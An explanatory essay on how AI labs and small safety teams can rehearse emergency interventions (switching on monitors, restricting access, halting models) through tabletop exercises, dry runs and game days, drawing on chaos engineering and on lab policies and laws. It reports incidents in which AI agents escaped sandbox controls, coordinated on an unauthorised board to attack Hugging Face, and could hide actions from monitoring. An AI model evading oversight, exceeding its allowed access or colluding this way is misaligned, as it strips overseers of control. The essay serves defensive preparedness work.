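# Game days and tabletop drills for AI lab safety interventions

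## What a drill is, and what an AI lab would rehearse

A safety drill at an AI lab is a planned rehearsal of an emergency measure by the people who would carry it out. These measures, called interventions, are steps that a company building advanced AI models can take at short notice when a model behaves dangerously or someone misuses it. Examples include switching on a monitor, restricting access to a model and halting a model. The methods of rehearsal come from older fields. Computer-security teams and emergency managers hold tabletop exercises, in which they talk through an invented incident. Web companies hold game days, in which they break parts of their own systems on purpose to see how the machines and the staff respond.

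### Why a lab would prepare before an incident

A lab can become more willing to interrupt its own work within days of an incident, but that willingness may not last. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI (AI models that can act using software tools) bypassed the controls on their internet access during a security test. They reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. That pause lasted 11 days, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's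 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Eleven days is little time to build an intervention from scratch. If a team starts during the pause, it must write the software, find out whose permission it needs and persuade other teams to accept the result, while the company is busy with the incident. A team that already has a working monitor and a runbook (written steps for carrying out and undoing an intervention, including who may order it) can ask for a decision on the first day.

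OpenAI's record supports this argument only in part. The company improved its monitoring and shutdown systems after the incident that exposed the need, whereas rehearsal should prompt such improvements before an incident. But it also got a good deal done in the time it had. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline training environments and a campaign in which its strongest models attacked the new boundaries. A lab can evidently improvise if its leaders want to act. The restart on 1 October also doesn't prove that concern had faded, since by OpenAI's account it followed the repairs.

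Writers on AI policy have made the same case about governments. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* treats swings in political interest as inevitable and recommends drafting rules that have no chance of being adopted today, so that they are ready when interest returns. A LessWrong essay, *The AI Safety community*, says the leading media largely settle how the public understands an event in its first 48 to 72 hours. Applying either claim inside a company is an inference, but a plausible one, because executives' attention also shifts.

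*Against Wake-Up Calls* (Leicht) objects that people who wait for a shock to change minds seldom specify which shock they expect, and so prepare badly for it. That is a fair objection to vague plans, but it applies less to a drill, because someone has to write down what happened, who noticed and what they may do about it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, asks for similar detail, advising labs to lay out intended responses to defined scenarios. People still dispute whether will or ability is what labs lack after an incident. Rehearsing a halt doesn't help if the leadership refuses to stop a model, but it does help if the leadership agrees and the halt would otherwise take four days. Junior staff can also do something about preparation. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris,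 2025) describes a hypothetical group of such staff, ten worried employees with little political capital.

### The three interventions

**Switching on a monitor.** A monitor is software that reads what AI systems do or write and flags what looks unsafe, so that a person or program can act on it. To switch one on, engineers route records through it, such as the text a model produces or the commands an agent runs, and arrange for somebody to receive the flags. Normally, the people who operate the lab's logging and model-serving systems can do this, and the security team receives the alerts. Privacy and legal staff usually have a say if the records contain customers' text. A monitor can still miss a lot when it is on. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents at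 OpenAI could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

**Restricting access.** This intervention narrows who may use a model, or what the model may reach. The lab can revoke the keys that outside customers' programs use to call the model, or reserve a dangerous capability for a vetted group. It can also remove a model from the tools its own staff use every day. For an agent, it can take away passwords, tools or network connections, as OpenAI did when it barred internet access from its research environments. The engineers who manage accounts and permissions can often make the change in minutes, but they seldom have the authority to cut off a paying customer. Product, sales and legal staff tend to make that decision.

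**Halting a model** means stopping all its runs, whether in training, evaluation, internal use or public service, so that nothing continues or restarts. An engineer on call for the computing cluster can usually kill a job, but the decision to stop a large training run normally belongs to research leaders or executives, because idle chips cost money and the schedule slips. Killing one job may not be enough, since cluster software often relaunches jobs that die, and other copies of the model may be running elsewhere. OpenAI's September pause covered both reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and internal use of its frontier models, which have to be stopped separately. Agents add a further difficulty, as Homeland Security Newswire explains, because they act through a harness, the software that connects a model to files, accounts and tools. Telling an agent to stop does little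 while the harness still lets it act.

### Three kinds of drill

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through what they would do in an invented incident, step by step, without touching any system. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), the US standards institute's handbook on the subject, describes a facilitator who presents a scenario and asks about roles, coordination and decisions. The facilitator may also hand out injects, which are new pieces of information, as the story unfolds. An hour of this can reveal that two managers each believe the other must approve a halt, but not whether the halt command works. The exercise can also drift into entertainment. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, one security researcher told Hurley that teams end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" when they have no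 clear aim.

A dry run carries out the real procedure on a test copy of the system. An engineer might start a small training job on spare machines, follow the runbook to stop it, and check an hour later that it is still stopped. Grance and colleagues' closest term is "functional exercise", in which staff perform their duties in a simulated operational environment. A dry run reveals wrong commands and missing permissions if the copy resembles the original in those respects.

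A game day takes place on the live system. The organisers apply a real fault or intervention, within agreed limits, and the people who normally respond do so. It resembles in realism what Grance and colleagues call a "test", which should run as close to the operational environment as possible. But they use "test" for trials of equipment and "exercise" for trials of people and plans, and a game day tries both.

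"Drill" is a convenient word for tabletops, dry runs and game days, though emergency managers use it more narrowly. *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill* sets out their scheme for Californian hospitals, which has seven types of exercise, each either discussion-based or operations-based. By that division, tabletops are discussion-based, while dry runs and game days are operations-based.

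| | Tabletop exercise | Dry run | Game day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halt, as an example | Staff describe how they would stop a training run | Staff stop a small run on a test cluster | Staff stop a real run, chosen and agreed beforehand |
| Cost | Low: a few people for an hour or two, plus preparation | Moderate: engineers' time and a usable test copy | High: planning, people on standby and lost work |
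| Realism | Good for decisions and authority, poor for technology | Good for commands and permissions, poor for scale and pressure | Highest, for people and machines together |
| Risk | Almost none to systems | Small, if the copy is truly separate | Real: users or research may suffer if the limits fail |

### Where the methods come from

Jesse Robbins created GameDay at Amazon in the early 2000s. Wikipedia's *Chaos engineering* dates it to 2003, while Robbins himself says "2003/2004" in *Learning to Embrace Failure*. He had trained as a firefighter and took the idea of regular practice from the fire service. According to USENIX's *GameDay*, a report of one of his talks, he opened with a fire chief's saying, "You don’t choose the moment, the moment chooses you." His exercises began with company-wide briefings, often months ahead, that announced the loss of a data centre without naming the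 centre or the exact time. His team then cut the power. In one exercise, he scripted a fire to the minute and phoned the operations team with updates while posing as facilities staff. Robbins reasoned that failures will happen anyway, but that a company can often choose when to learn from them.

Google started its Disaster Recovery Testing programme, DiRT, in 2006. According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, site reliability engineers (the staff who keep Google's services running) founded it and began with role-playing exercises, so Google too talked through failures before causing real ones. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, describes in Robbins and colleagues how it came to include round-the-clock exercises that lasted 72 to 96 hours and involved hundreds of engineers. Google gave three to four months' notice of these. Some exercises disrupted technology, for example by corrupting stored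 data, while others disrupted staffing. The organisers might make a whole team unreachable for 72 hours, so that neighbouring teams had to manage without it.

Netflix made the practice continuous. Its program Chaos Monkey, which *Chaos engineering* dates to 2011, picks at random some of the virtual machines that run the company's live services and terminates them, in working hours only, so that engineers are there to respond. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, all of them Netflix engineers, gave the name in their title to the wider discipline: experimenting on a distributed system to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions in live use. An experiment has four parts, which *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, the field's short manifesto, lists in the same way:

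1. Define normal behaviour as a measurable output of the system.
2. Predict that this output will stay normal both in a group that suffers the fault and in a control group that does not.
3. Inject the fault, such as a crashed server or a severed connection.
4. Compare the groups, and try to prove the prediction wrong.

Netflix's main measure of normal behaviour is the number of users who start a video each second. Basiri and colleagues illustrate the method with the service that records where a viewer stopped watching. The engineers would choose a small percentage of users, divide them into two groups and make every request to that service fail for one group. If both groups start videos at about the same rate, the engineers can be more confident that Netflix can work without the service, and if the rates differ, they have found a weakness to repair.

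Testing a monitor fits this pattern fairly well. Suppose a lab wants to know whether a monitor covers the agents its staff use. The team could measure normal behaviour by the number of actions the agents take per minute. It predicts that the monitor will receive every action and that the agents will not slow down noticeably. The team then switches the monitor on for a tenth of the agents, plants a harmless action that should raise a flag, and compares that tenth with the rest.

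### Where the analogy holds and where it strains

AI labs and operators of large distributed systems, such as Netflix, have similar reasons to rehearse for failures. Basiri and colleagues argue that nobody can write a complete specification of a large distributed system, so engineers have to learn its behaviour by observing it. They cite a study that traced 92% of catastrophic failures to the mishandling of non-fatal errors. The code that handles such errors runs only after something has gone wrong, and engineers are tempted to test the common case instead. An AI lab's emergency halt is also code that runs only when something has gone wrong, and it depends on an approval process that staff use just as rarely. A lab also changes its systems as constantly as Netflix does, so confidence from past tests fades in both settings.

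A web company runs drills to test whether a service survives a fault, while an AI lab would run a safety drill to test whether people can deliberately stop or constrain a service that is working properly. Netflix worries when video starts fall, but the aim of a halt drill is for activity to fall to zero, so the worrying result is anything that keeps running. A halt may also have no control group, since a lab cannot stop half of a single training run and watch the other half.

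This reversal changes the internal politics. At Amazon and Google, nearly everyone wanted the website to stay up, and drills served that goal. Even so, and although both programmes had executive support from early on, Krishnan met significant pushback from departments that saw only risk and expense. In a lab, a researcher whose run is stopped or a product manager whose customers lose access may think the intervention itself is a mistake. A safety drill therefore has to test whether people still follow an order when a senior colleague objects, which Chaos Monkey never tested.

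Unlike servers, agents sometimes look for a way around the switch. METR's investigation of the July incident found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. NIST, NSA and CISA advise labs to assume, when designing security controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit weak points. Homeland Security Newswire therefore recommends a "stand-down drill", which checks that agents told to stop have lost their access and are doing nothing. The drill must involve agents working as a team. Even so, a drill in which every agent complies is weak evidence about what would happen if an agent resisted.

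Frequent repetition is also harder to carry over to an AI lab. Chaos Monkey runs every weekday, and Netflix rehearses the loss of an entire cloud region once a month. No lab will stop its largest training run monthly for practice. Web companies are also reluctant to disrupt live systems, though less so. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of how practitioners use chaos engineering, found fewer sources that dealt with experiments on live systems than with defining normal behaviour, although live experiments are a founding principle of the field. Even Netflix only simulates the loss of a region, because it cannot switch off one that belongs to Amazon. Its engineers redirect users as though the region had failed and watch what happens. A lab can compromise too, by running frequent automatic checks on its monitors and permissions, regularly halting small runs, and halting something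 important live only when a natural break in the work allows it.

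## What labs and laws already say about drills

A company or legislature that wants a lab to be ready for an emergency can ask for a plan, a capability (such as a command that stops a training run), or a rehearsal in which people practice using the plan and the command. Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised rehearsals in writing, but in documents they have since replaced. The laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) mostly build on plans that the companies write themselves.

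### Anthropic's readiness clause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, the company undertook to write internal safety procedures for incidents, and gave three examples:

- pausing training because a model has reached a Capability Threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards
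- responding to a security incident that involves model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- responding to severe jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its restrictions) or other vulnerabilities in a model already in use, if necessary by restricting access

Anthropic then promised to "run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios".

The first example covers only part of a halt, since the model may stay in use. The last includes restricting access. The list doesn't include switching on a monitor, but elsewhere in the policy Anthropic named more sensitive automated monitoring as a stopgap for when full safeguards were not ready. Other stopgaps were blocking a model's responses and falling back on a weaker model in a particular domain. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy,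 could approve such measures, so the organiser of a drill knows whose approval to rehearse getting.

Anthropic did not specify how often it would hold exercises, what kind they would be, who would take part or whether anyone outside the company would hear the results. A single hour's discussion would arguably have satisfied the promise. The policy did provide for a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company had kept its main procedural commitments. But the review was to cover compliance, not outcomes, so a reviewer could have confirmed that Anthropic held an exercise on pausing training without learning whether the pause would have worked.

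Anthropic has since removed the clause. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, doesn't promise exercises or list incident scenarios. The change notes for versions 3.1 to 3.4 don't mention a removal, so Anthropic most likely dropped the clause in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes that version as a comprehensive rewrite.

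In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic no longer promises to practise a pause, though it still expects that it might need one. It commits to delaying development and deployment if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over competitors but no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

Anthropic may still hold exercises, even though its policy no longer mentions them. The company says it wants to limit the policy to its most central measures and that it covers legal requirements, such as California's, in separate documents. But outsiders can no longer hold the company to the removed sentence, and a team inside can no longer quote it when asking for permission to run an exercise.

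Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must describe its safeguards and discuss how effective they are. A measured result from a drill would be good evidence for such a report. Publicly reporting on exercises would also be consistent with the company's past disclosures. In October 2024 it disclosed that one round of evaluations had finished three days late, a smaller lapse than a missed drill.

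### OpenAI's safety drills

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a December 2023 draft, listed "safety drills" alongside outside audits as a form of accountability. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that weighs evidence of catastrophic risk and advises the leadership, would call for the drills, and the draft recommended at least one a year. OpenAI aimed to build "muscle memory" by working out default responses to foreseeable emergencies and practising them.

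OpenAI also wanted to learn how to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture", a frank admission that commercial pressure could defeat a response that works technically. This pressure is difficult to test, because people feel little of it in a drill they know will cost the company nothing.

Under the draft, the panel's chair could only recommend a drill. OpenAI's leadership would decide whether to hold it, and the board could overrule the leadership. The people whose reactions most needed testing could therefore refuse the drill.

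The draft describes a scenario in which the Preparedness team, which assessed dangerous capabilities at the time, discovers a much better way of prompting models. The team forecasts that a model now in training will reach "critical" cybersecurity risk within six months, and asks for an urgent review. The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive agree, and training may not continue until safeguards are in place. An organiser could use this scenario for a tabletop exercise almost as it stands, but would need to add someone who disagrees.

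The yearly drills come from a draft that OpenAI replaced in April 2025, so a reader would need to check the framework in force before quoting them as a current promise. The Safety Advisory Group still oversees the *Preparedness Framework*, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes new Safeguards Reports, which set out how the company designs safeguards and verifies that they work. The group reviews these reports before it advises on a release. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

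OpenAI has also disbanded its Preparedness team. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which relays a Financial Times report, places this soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts the team as the third safety structure the company has taken apart, but cautions that the order of events does not prove a connection. OpenAI still has the Safety Advisory Group, which was to call for drills, but not the team whose forecasts would have suggested what to rehearse.

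In October 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", a description that fits tabletop exercises. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* repeats the statement. The wider report was that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs were privately preparing for an AI system that damages critical infrastructure, such as banking, telecommunications or power.

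Some of this planning reportedly focused on how to educate Congress after a major incident, when lawmakers might try to slow or shut down AI development. Executives have good reason to rehearse that conversation, but doing so doesn't rehearse an intervention. The spokesperson's published remarks also leave out who took part, how often, and what anyone fixed afterwards.

OpenAI has been much more forthcoming about tests of its equipment. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says its models continuously attack its own containment, including by trying to contact agents they should be isolated from.

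The company also replayed the recorded activity of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the sealed-off environment they were running in), and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. This comes close to a dry run of a monitor, and 30 hours is a generous margin. But OpenAI built the system after that incident, so the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be. A replay also doesn't test the people who must read the alert and decide what to do.

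The real incident in September tested a little of that. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged the model's route to the internet within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Those figures are better evidence than the replay because nobody chose the fault in advance.

OpenAI has built a system called Control Room to halt its models. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, it can stop further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction. The control is in the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research job does not need its own off switch. This capability is valuable, but the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, and deciding to give it may take longer. The figure also covers research workloads, so it does not measure how long it would take to withdraw a model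 from customers.

### How an outside study grades the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the written safety policies that twelve companies published after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The researchers, most of them at SaferAI, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported the scores with quotations and reasons.

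Scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that followed its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The widest gap was in risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision. The median score was 20%, but a company that combined the best existing practices would have scored 75%. Anyone who wants clearer rules on who may stop a model could therefore borrow much of the wording from labs that already have it.

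The study found several problems that a drill would soon run into. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Participants in a tabletop exercise on halting a model would face that question within minutes. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, and staff can't rehearse a measure that doesn't exist yet. Stelling and colleagues found this weakness especially bad for loss of control, where companies mostly offer directions for research.

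The grades don't show whether a lab can stop a model. The researchers scored documents, and they acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its text. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and some of the scoring was a matter of judgement. Anthropic's first place also predates the rewrite of its policy.

Stelling and colleagues also noticed that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification, and they argue that outsiders need change logs to tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or retreating from them. A change log may not be enough, judging by Anthropic's readiness clause. Anthropic keeps a log, but in the entry for version 3.0 it says only that it rewrote the whole policy, and it refers readers elsewhere for a summary. To learn what happened to the exercises, a reader would have to compare the two versions.

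### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for risk management.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish such a framework. The framework must cover their internal use of models and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

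New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes AI companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the New York and California laws and for the EU's AI Act.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet what it understands to be the baseline requirements of the European and Californian rules. The document includes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Under this plan, when someone reports a possible incident or a monitor detects one, staff assess its severity and notify the right teams. Response teams then contain the problem and look for the cause. Staff also check whether the company must report to the authorities, and by when. Afterwards the company may hold a retrospective.

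The sequence is sensible, and the response teams give OpenAI a capability as well as a plan. But OpenAI doesn't promise in the document to rehearse any of it. The omission stands out because the document lists loss of control as a systemic risk and defines it partly as being unable to reliably shut down a model. OpenAI's reading doesn't settle what the law means, but it shows that a leading lab thinks it can comply without committing to drills.

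California's penalties may even discourage labs from committing to drills in their published frameworks. If a lab's framework promises a yearly halt drill and the lab skips it, the state could fine the lab, while a lab that promises no drills runs no such risk. This is a guess about the incentive, not a known motive. If it is right, a small team may find it easier to get drills into an internal work plan than into a published framework.

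OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted that security controls need to be tested as well as written down. OpenAI's framework provides for testing them through attacks by friendly testers, vulnerability scans and outside audits. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for independent testing by expert attackers, and for auditors to sample the security controls and check that they worked in practice. For pausing training, it called only for exercises and set no standard for them to meet.

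An off switch, like a lock, should be tested before anyone relies on it. Tom's Hardware mentions a startup that had to pause testing after a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. Until then, a plan that listed the switch would have looked complete. A drill's organiser can therefore ask for the dated record that security staff already expect, showing that someone gave the order, that the model stopped, and how long it took.

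## How a small team can start without wider sponsorship

The staff most likely to want such a record often cannot order anyone to produce it. They may work on safety in a company whose leaders have other priorities, and if they wait for an executive's approval, the drill may never happen. Several kinds of drill don't need that approval, though the organisers always need the agreement of anyone whose systems or time they use.

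### Ten people and a small budget

In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines a company that occasionally talks about the risks of AI but doesn't take misalignment seriously. Misalignment is the danger that a model pursues goals its developers never intended. Ten employees do take it seriously. As at many startups, people who want something done can often just do it, so the ten have some freedom as long as leaving them alone is easier than firing them.

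A team of ten people needs safety measures that take few resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagines such a team having 3% of the company's computing power. The measures must also require very little from anyone else, because the company will reverse a measure that makes other people's work harder. The team can still build something complicated if nobody outside it has to deal with the complexity.

Readers of the essay doubted that much would fit within these limits. One commenter thought that almost nothing useful leaves everyone else's workflow alone, and that Shlegeris underestimated how complex a large company's live systems are. The commenter later made an exception for software that monitors the company's internal use of AI after the fact, which would hamper some people's work but probably not by much. Another reader added that a busy company treats something that barely works as working,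 so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

The first commenter also thought 3% of the compute was too high. Ten people are 1% of about 1,000 researchers, so the commenter started at 1% of the compute, then cut that to perhaps 0.3% because a safety team doesn't do compute-hungry work and the company would value its results less than other researchers'. Another commenter defended the higher figure, arguing that a company might readily support obviously reasonable projects, such as monitoring. The first commenter still thought 0.3% was enough for useful safety work, so the two disagreed less than it might seem from their figures.

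Another objection was that a company may keep its departments apart, so that the ten can't inspect risky projects themselves and must find someone inside each one to do it. The sceptic replied that nobody has to arrange this, because information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people. A company might also decide that worried staff are troublemakers and stop hiring them, or a small trusted group might do the most important work in secret.

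Shlegeris has become less enthusiastic about relying on a few insiders with techniques that need few resources. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from June 2026, he still thinks it reasonably likely that such insiders will be an important source of safety, but he now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. Drills could serve either approach, since they need few resources and the team can show a documented failure to a reluctant manager.

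### How far drills escape the objections

Drills need so little compute that the argument over it hardly matters. A tabletop exercise needs a room and some notes. A dry run of a halt needs a small job on spare machines, which even a team with 0.3% of the company's compute could run.

The objection about workflow is harder to answer. A tabletop changes nobody's tools, so the company has nothing to reverse, but the repairs that follow may well change them. Suppose the participants discover that the monitor doesn't cover agents started from one internal tool. Finding the gap took an hour, but to close it, the tool's owners must send their records somewhere new, and they have other work. The drill helps mainly by giving the organisers a specific fault to point to, which is a better argument than a general worry when they ask someone to change a working system.

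To discuss a halt sensibly in a drill, participants need to know which jobs restart by themselves, who holds administrator rights and who answers the phone at night. Much of this is known only to staff in other teams. The sceptical commenter on *Ten people on the inside* counted having to "bug other people to get the info you need" as a burden on workflow, and drills impose that burden too. But a drill does at least show participants what they don't know. A good result for a first tabletop is a list of questions that nobody in the room could answer, each with the name of someone to ask. If a secretive inner group runs the most dangerous models, though, a team outside it can't rehearse much that matters.

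### An example team and its ladder of steps

Suppose a five-person team at a lab owns one internal monitor, which covers the AI agents that the company's own staff use. The team can change the monitor's code, settings and runbook, but has no authority over training or model serving (the systems that run models and answer requests). Another team supplies the monitor's records, and the security team's on-call staff receive its flags. The team's manager can spare them some hours, but they have no executive sponsor.

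They can start with what they control and ask for more as they have more to show. The times below are rough estimates.

| Step | Whose permission | Other teams' time | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper walk-through by one member | Nobody's, beyond normal freedom at work | None | Missing steps and outdated contacts in the runbook |
| Tabletop within the team | The team's manager | None | Disagreements about roles, and questions nobody can answer |
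| An hour with one on-call engineer from another team | The engineer, and the engineer's manager if need be | One hour | Wrong beliefs about the other team's systems |
| Dry run on a test copy | The owner of the test copy | Up to a few hours, if the owner helps | Wrong commands, missing permissions and actual timings |
| Joint game day | The owner of the live system, with security staff informed | Perhaps half a day for several people | Whether staff and live systems work together |

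In a **paper walk-through**, one member reads the runbook line by line and writes down who would do each step, what permission that person needs and what should happen next. *Disasterpiece Theater* describes a similar practice at Slack, the messaging company. Before breaking anything, the host of an exercise writes out the exact commands, the machines they will affect and the logs to watch, and predicts what users will notice. Just by reviewing one such plan, Slack's engineers spotted that a server could hand out stale data after losing and regaining its connection. They confirmed the fault in the development environment and fixed it. They knew the system well, however, and a lone reader will find less in a runbook that depends on other people's systems.

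A small team can start with a tabletop drill among its own members. Suppose one member of a five-person team spends 4 hours preparing a scenario, all five discuss it for 1 hour, and someone spends 2 hours writing up the result. The drill takes 4 + 5 + 2 = 11 person-hours. Four a year would take 44 hours, or about half a percent of the team's working time if each person works 1,800 hours a year. A manager can approve that without asking anyone. This total excludes fixing the problems the drill finds, which may take far longer than the drill itself.

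Preparation and writing take more than half of the 11 hours, and a language model might do some of that work. Anwar and Liu (2025) tried a version of this idea in *AgentBnB*. They observe that ordinary cybersecurity tabletops are hard to repeat because they need extensive planning, coordination between roles and a dedicated facilitator. Their program turns a card game about responding to a cyberattack into a browser game for one person. The player tries to uncover four hidden stages of an attack by choosing investigative procedures, and a dice roll decides whether each one works. Language models play the teammates, and a separate assistant gives hints.

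Four graduate students tried the program, each playing alone for about an hour after a 10-minute briefing. On a five-point scale, they rated their willingness to use it at 4.25 on average, compared with 2.25 for the card game. But they never played the card game during the study, and one failed an attention check. All four got full marks on a three-question quiz, but they took it only after playing, so Anwar and Liu could not tell whether anyone had learned anything. The pilot suggests little more than that one person can work through an invented incident without a human facilitator. Playing alone also removes the disagreements between colleagues that a tabletop should bring out.

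The five could more safely ask a model to draft the scenario and a few injects, then correct the draft themselves. They should keep their notes on the monitor's blind spots away from any model the monitor watches.

**An hour with an on-call engineer.** The team takes its unanswered questions to one person who would receive its request in an emergency. It might ask a model-serving engineer what they would do if a stranger phoned at three in the morning and asked them to cut off an agent's access, whether they would believe the caller, and whether they could do it alone. An hour of one person's time is a small request, and the conversation can correct several assumptions. The engineer may be wrong too, so the team should check important answers against the system's settings or in a dry run.

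Slack's *Break Stuff on Purpose* describes a dry run by the team that looked after the company's internal dashboards. When the dashboards failed in January 2024, the team discovered that its latest backup was almost two years old and its runbook was out of date. It fixed both, then invited all its members to a drill on a quiet Thursday morning and filled the disks of a development copy until it failed. The new backup restored everything, but recovery took longer than the one-hour target, partly because people didn't understand some of the runbook's commands and had trouble copying them. The team also found that it needed to add some firewall rules.

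They owned the system and thanked their managers for the freedom to improve it. The example team has that freedom only over its monitor, so a test copy of the monitor is the obvious place to start. The team could stop sending records to the copy and time how long anyone takes to notice, which may be longer than expected. *Another journey of chaos engineering (Stitch Fix)* (Wong and Burns, 2018) describes the first game day held by Bruce Wong's team at the communications company Twilio, on a staging system (a copy used before launch). James Burns began shutting down machines one at a time, and the team didn't see the effect until 45 minutes in, when every machine was off. The engineers had been watching their dashboards throughout, but the dashboards didn't yet show the health of the whole system.

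In a **joint game day**, the system's owner takes part as a host. After an incident in which a configuration tool failed, one of Slack's engineers planned an exercise with the tool's maintainers that cut the tool off from the rest of Slack. The tool had an emergency mode for that situation, but it tried to post a notice to a Slack channel before making any change, so the change never went through while Slack was unreachable. Someone outside the team could have suspected this problem, but the maintainers were the ones who could trace it through the code and fix it.

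A small team can learn a good deal from exercises even if it never runs one on a live system. Slack starts each exercise in its development environment before deciding whether to continue, and it reports that some of its most valuable lessons came from that environment. O'Reilly's *Chaos Engineering Distilled* notes that organisations new to the practice more often hold game days in a safe staging environment than on the live system.

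Success at one step may make the next easier to arrange. After Wong's team had a smooth launch, other teams at Twilio began their own exercises. But Wong managed the team and had already founded a chaos engineering team at Netflix, so he had more standing than the five do. He and Burns were also promoting the practice when they told the story.

### Gaining other teams' cooperation

A request that takes little effort can still fail. Redwood Research lists other factors that affect whether a company agrees to a safety measure, including how easy the request is to understand, which groups happen to like it and how easy the result is to verify. "Please spend an hour on Thursday checking these twelve steps with us" is easier to understand and verify than "Please help us prepare for loss of control."

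A team can make its request look less like a private worry by citing a commitment that is still in force. An internal security policy that calls for tested procedures may persuade an engineering manager more than a public statement about catastrophe.

The team can also avoid most of the organising by joining an exercise that other people already run. PagerDuty's *Failure Friday* describes a one-hour meeting at the company, which sells software for alerting on-call staff. Engineers break parts of their own service with ordinary system commands, restoring each part after five minutes and checking that it works before breaking the next. Everyone knows about the meeting beforehand, and the team that owns the service watches its dashboards. PagerDuty was still holding these exercises ten years after the first. If a lab's reliability engineers have a similar meeting, the five could ask for one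 five-minute slot in which the owners of the logs interrupt the flow of logs to the monitor.

Using a maintenance window may take even less effort. When the logging team restarts its system for its own reasons, the five-person team can watch whether its monitor detects the gap and catches up afterwards. This only requires knowing the date, and it disturbs nobody.

People help more readily when they get something out of it. PagerDuty found that its exercises let new staff practise handling an outage at 11 a.m. on a Friday instead of 3 a.m. on a Saturday. The exercises also taught operations staff how developers investigate faults. The example team might offer to write the restart procedure that the serving engineers have never had time to document, or let them bring a new colleague to the session. One reader of *Ten people on the inside* suggested favouring safety measures that also improve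 the main product, for instance by catching jailbreaks, and a team could choose its drill scenarios the same way.

Slack invited staff to a two-hour incident exercise at midday, with lunch included. After a 15-minute refresher on the company's incident process, the organizers announced that the food order had fallen through and that getting lunch was now the exercise. Nobody needed technical expertise, and the team that had taken the original incident training spread the idea to others. An exercise like this doesn't rehearse an AI intervention, but colleagues who have enjoyed one exercise may be more willing to come to another. With ten guests, it takes 20 person-hours, nearly twice as many as the tabletop above.

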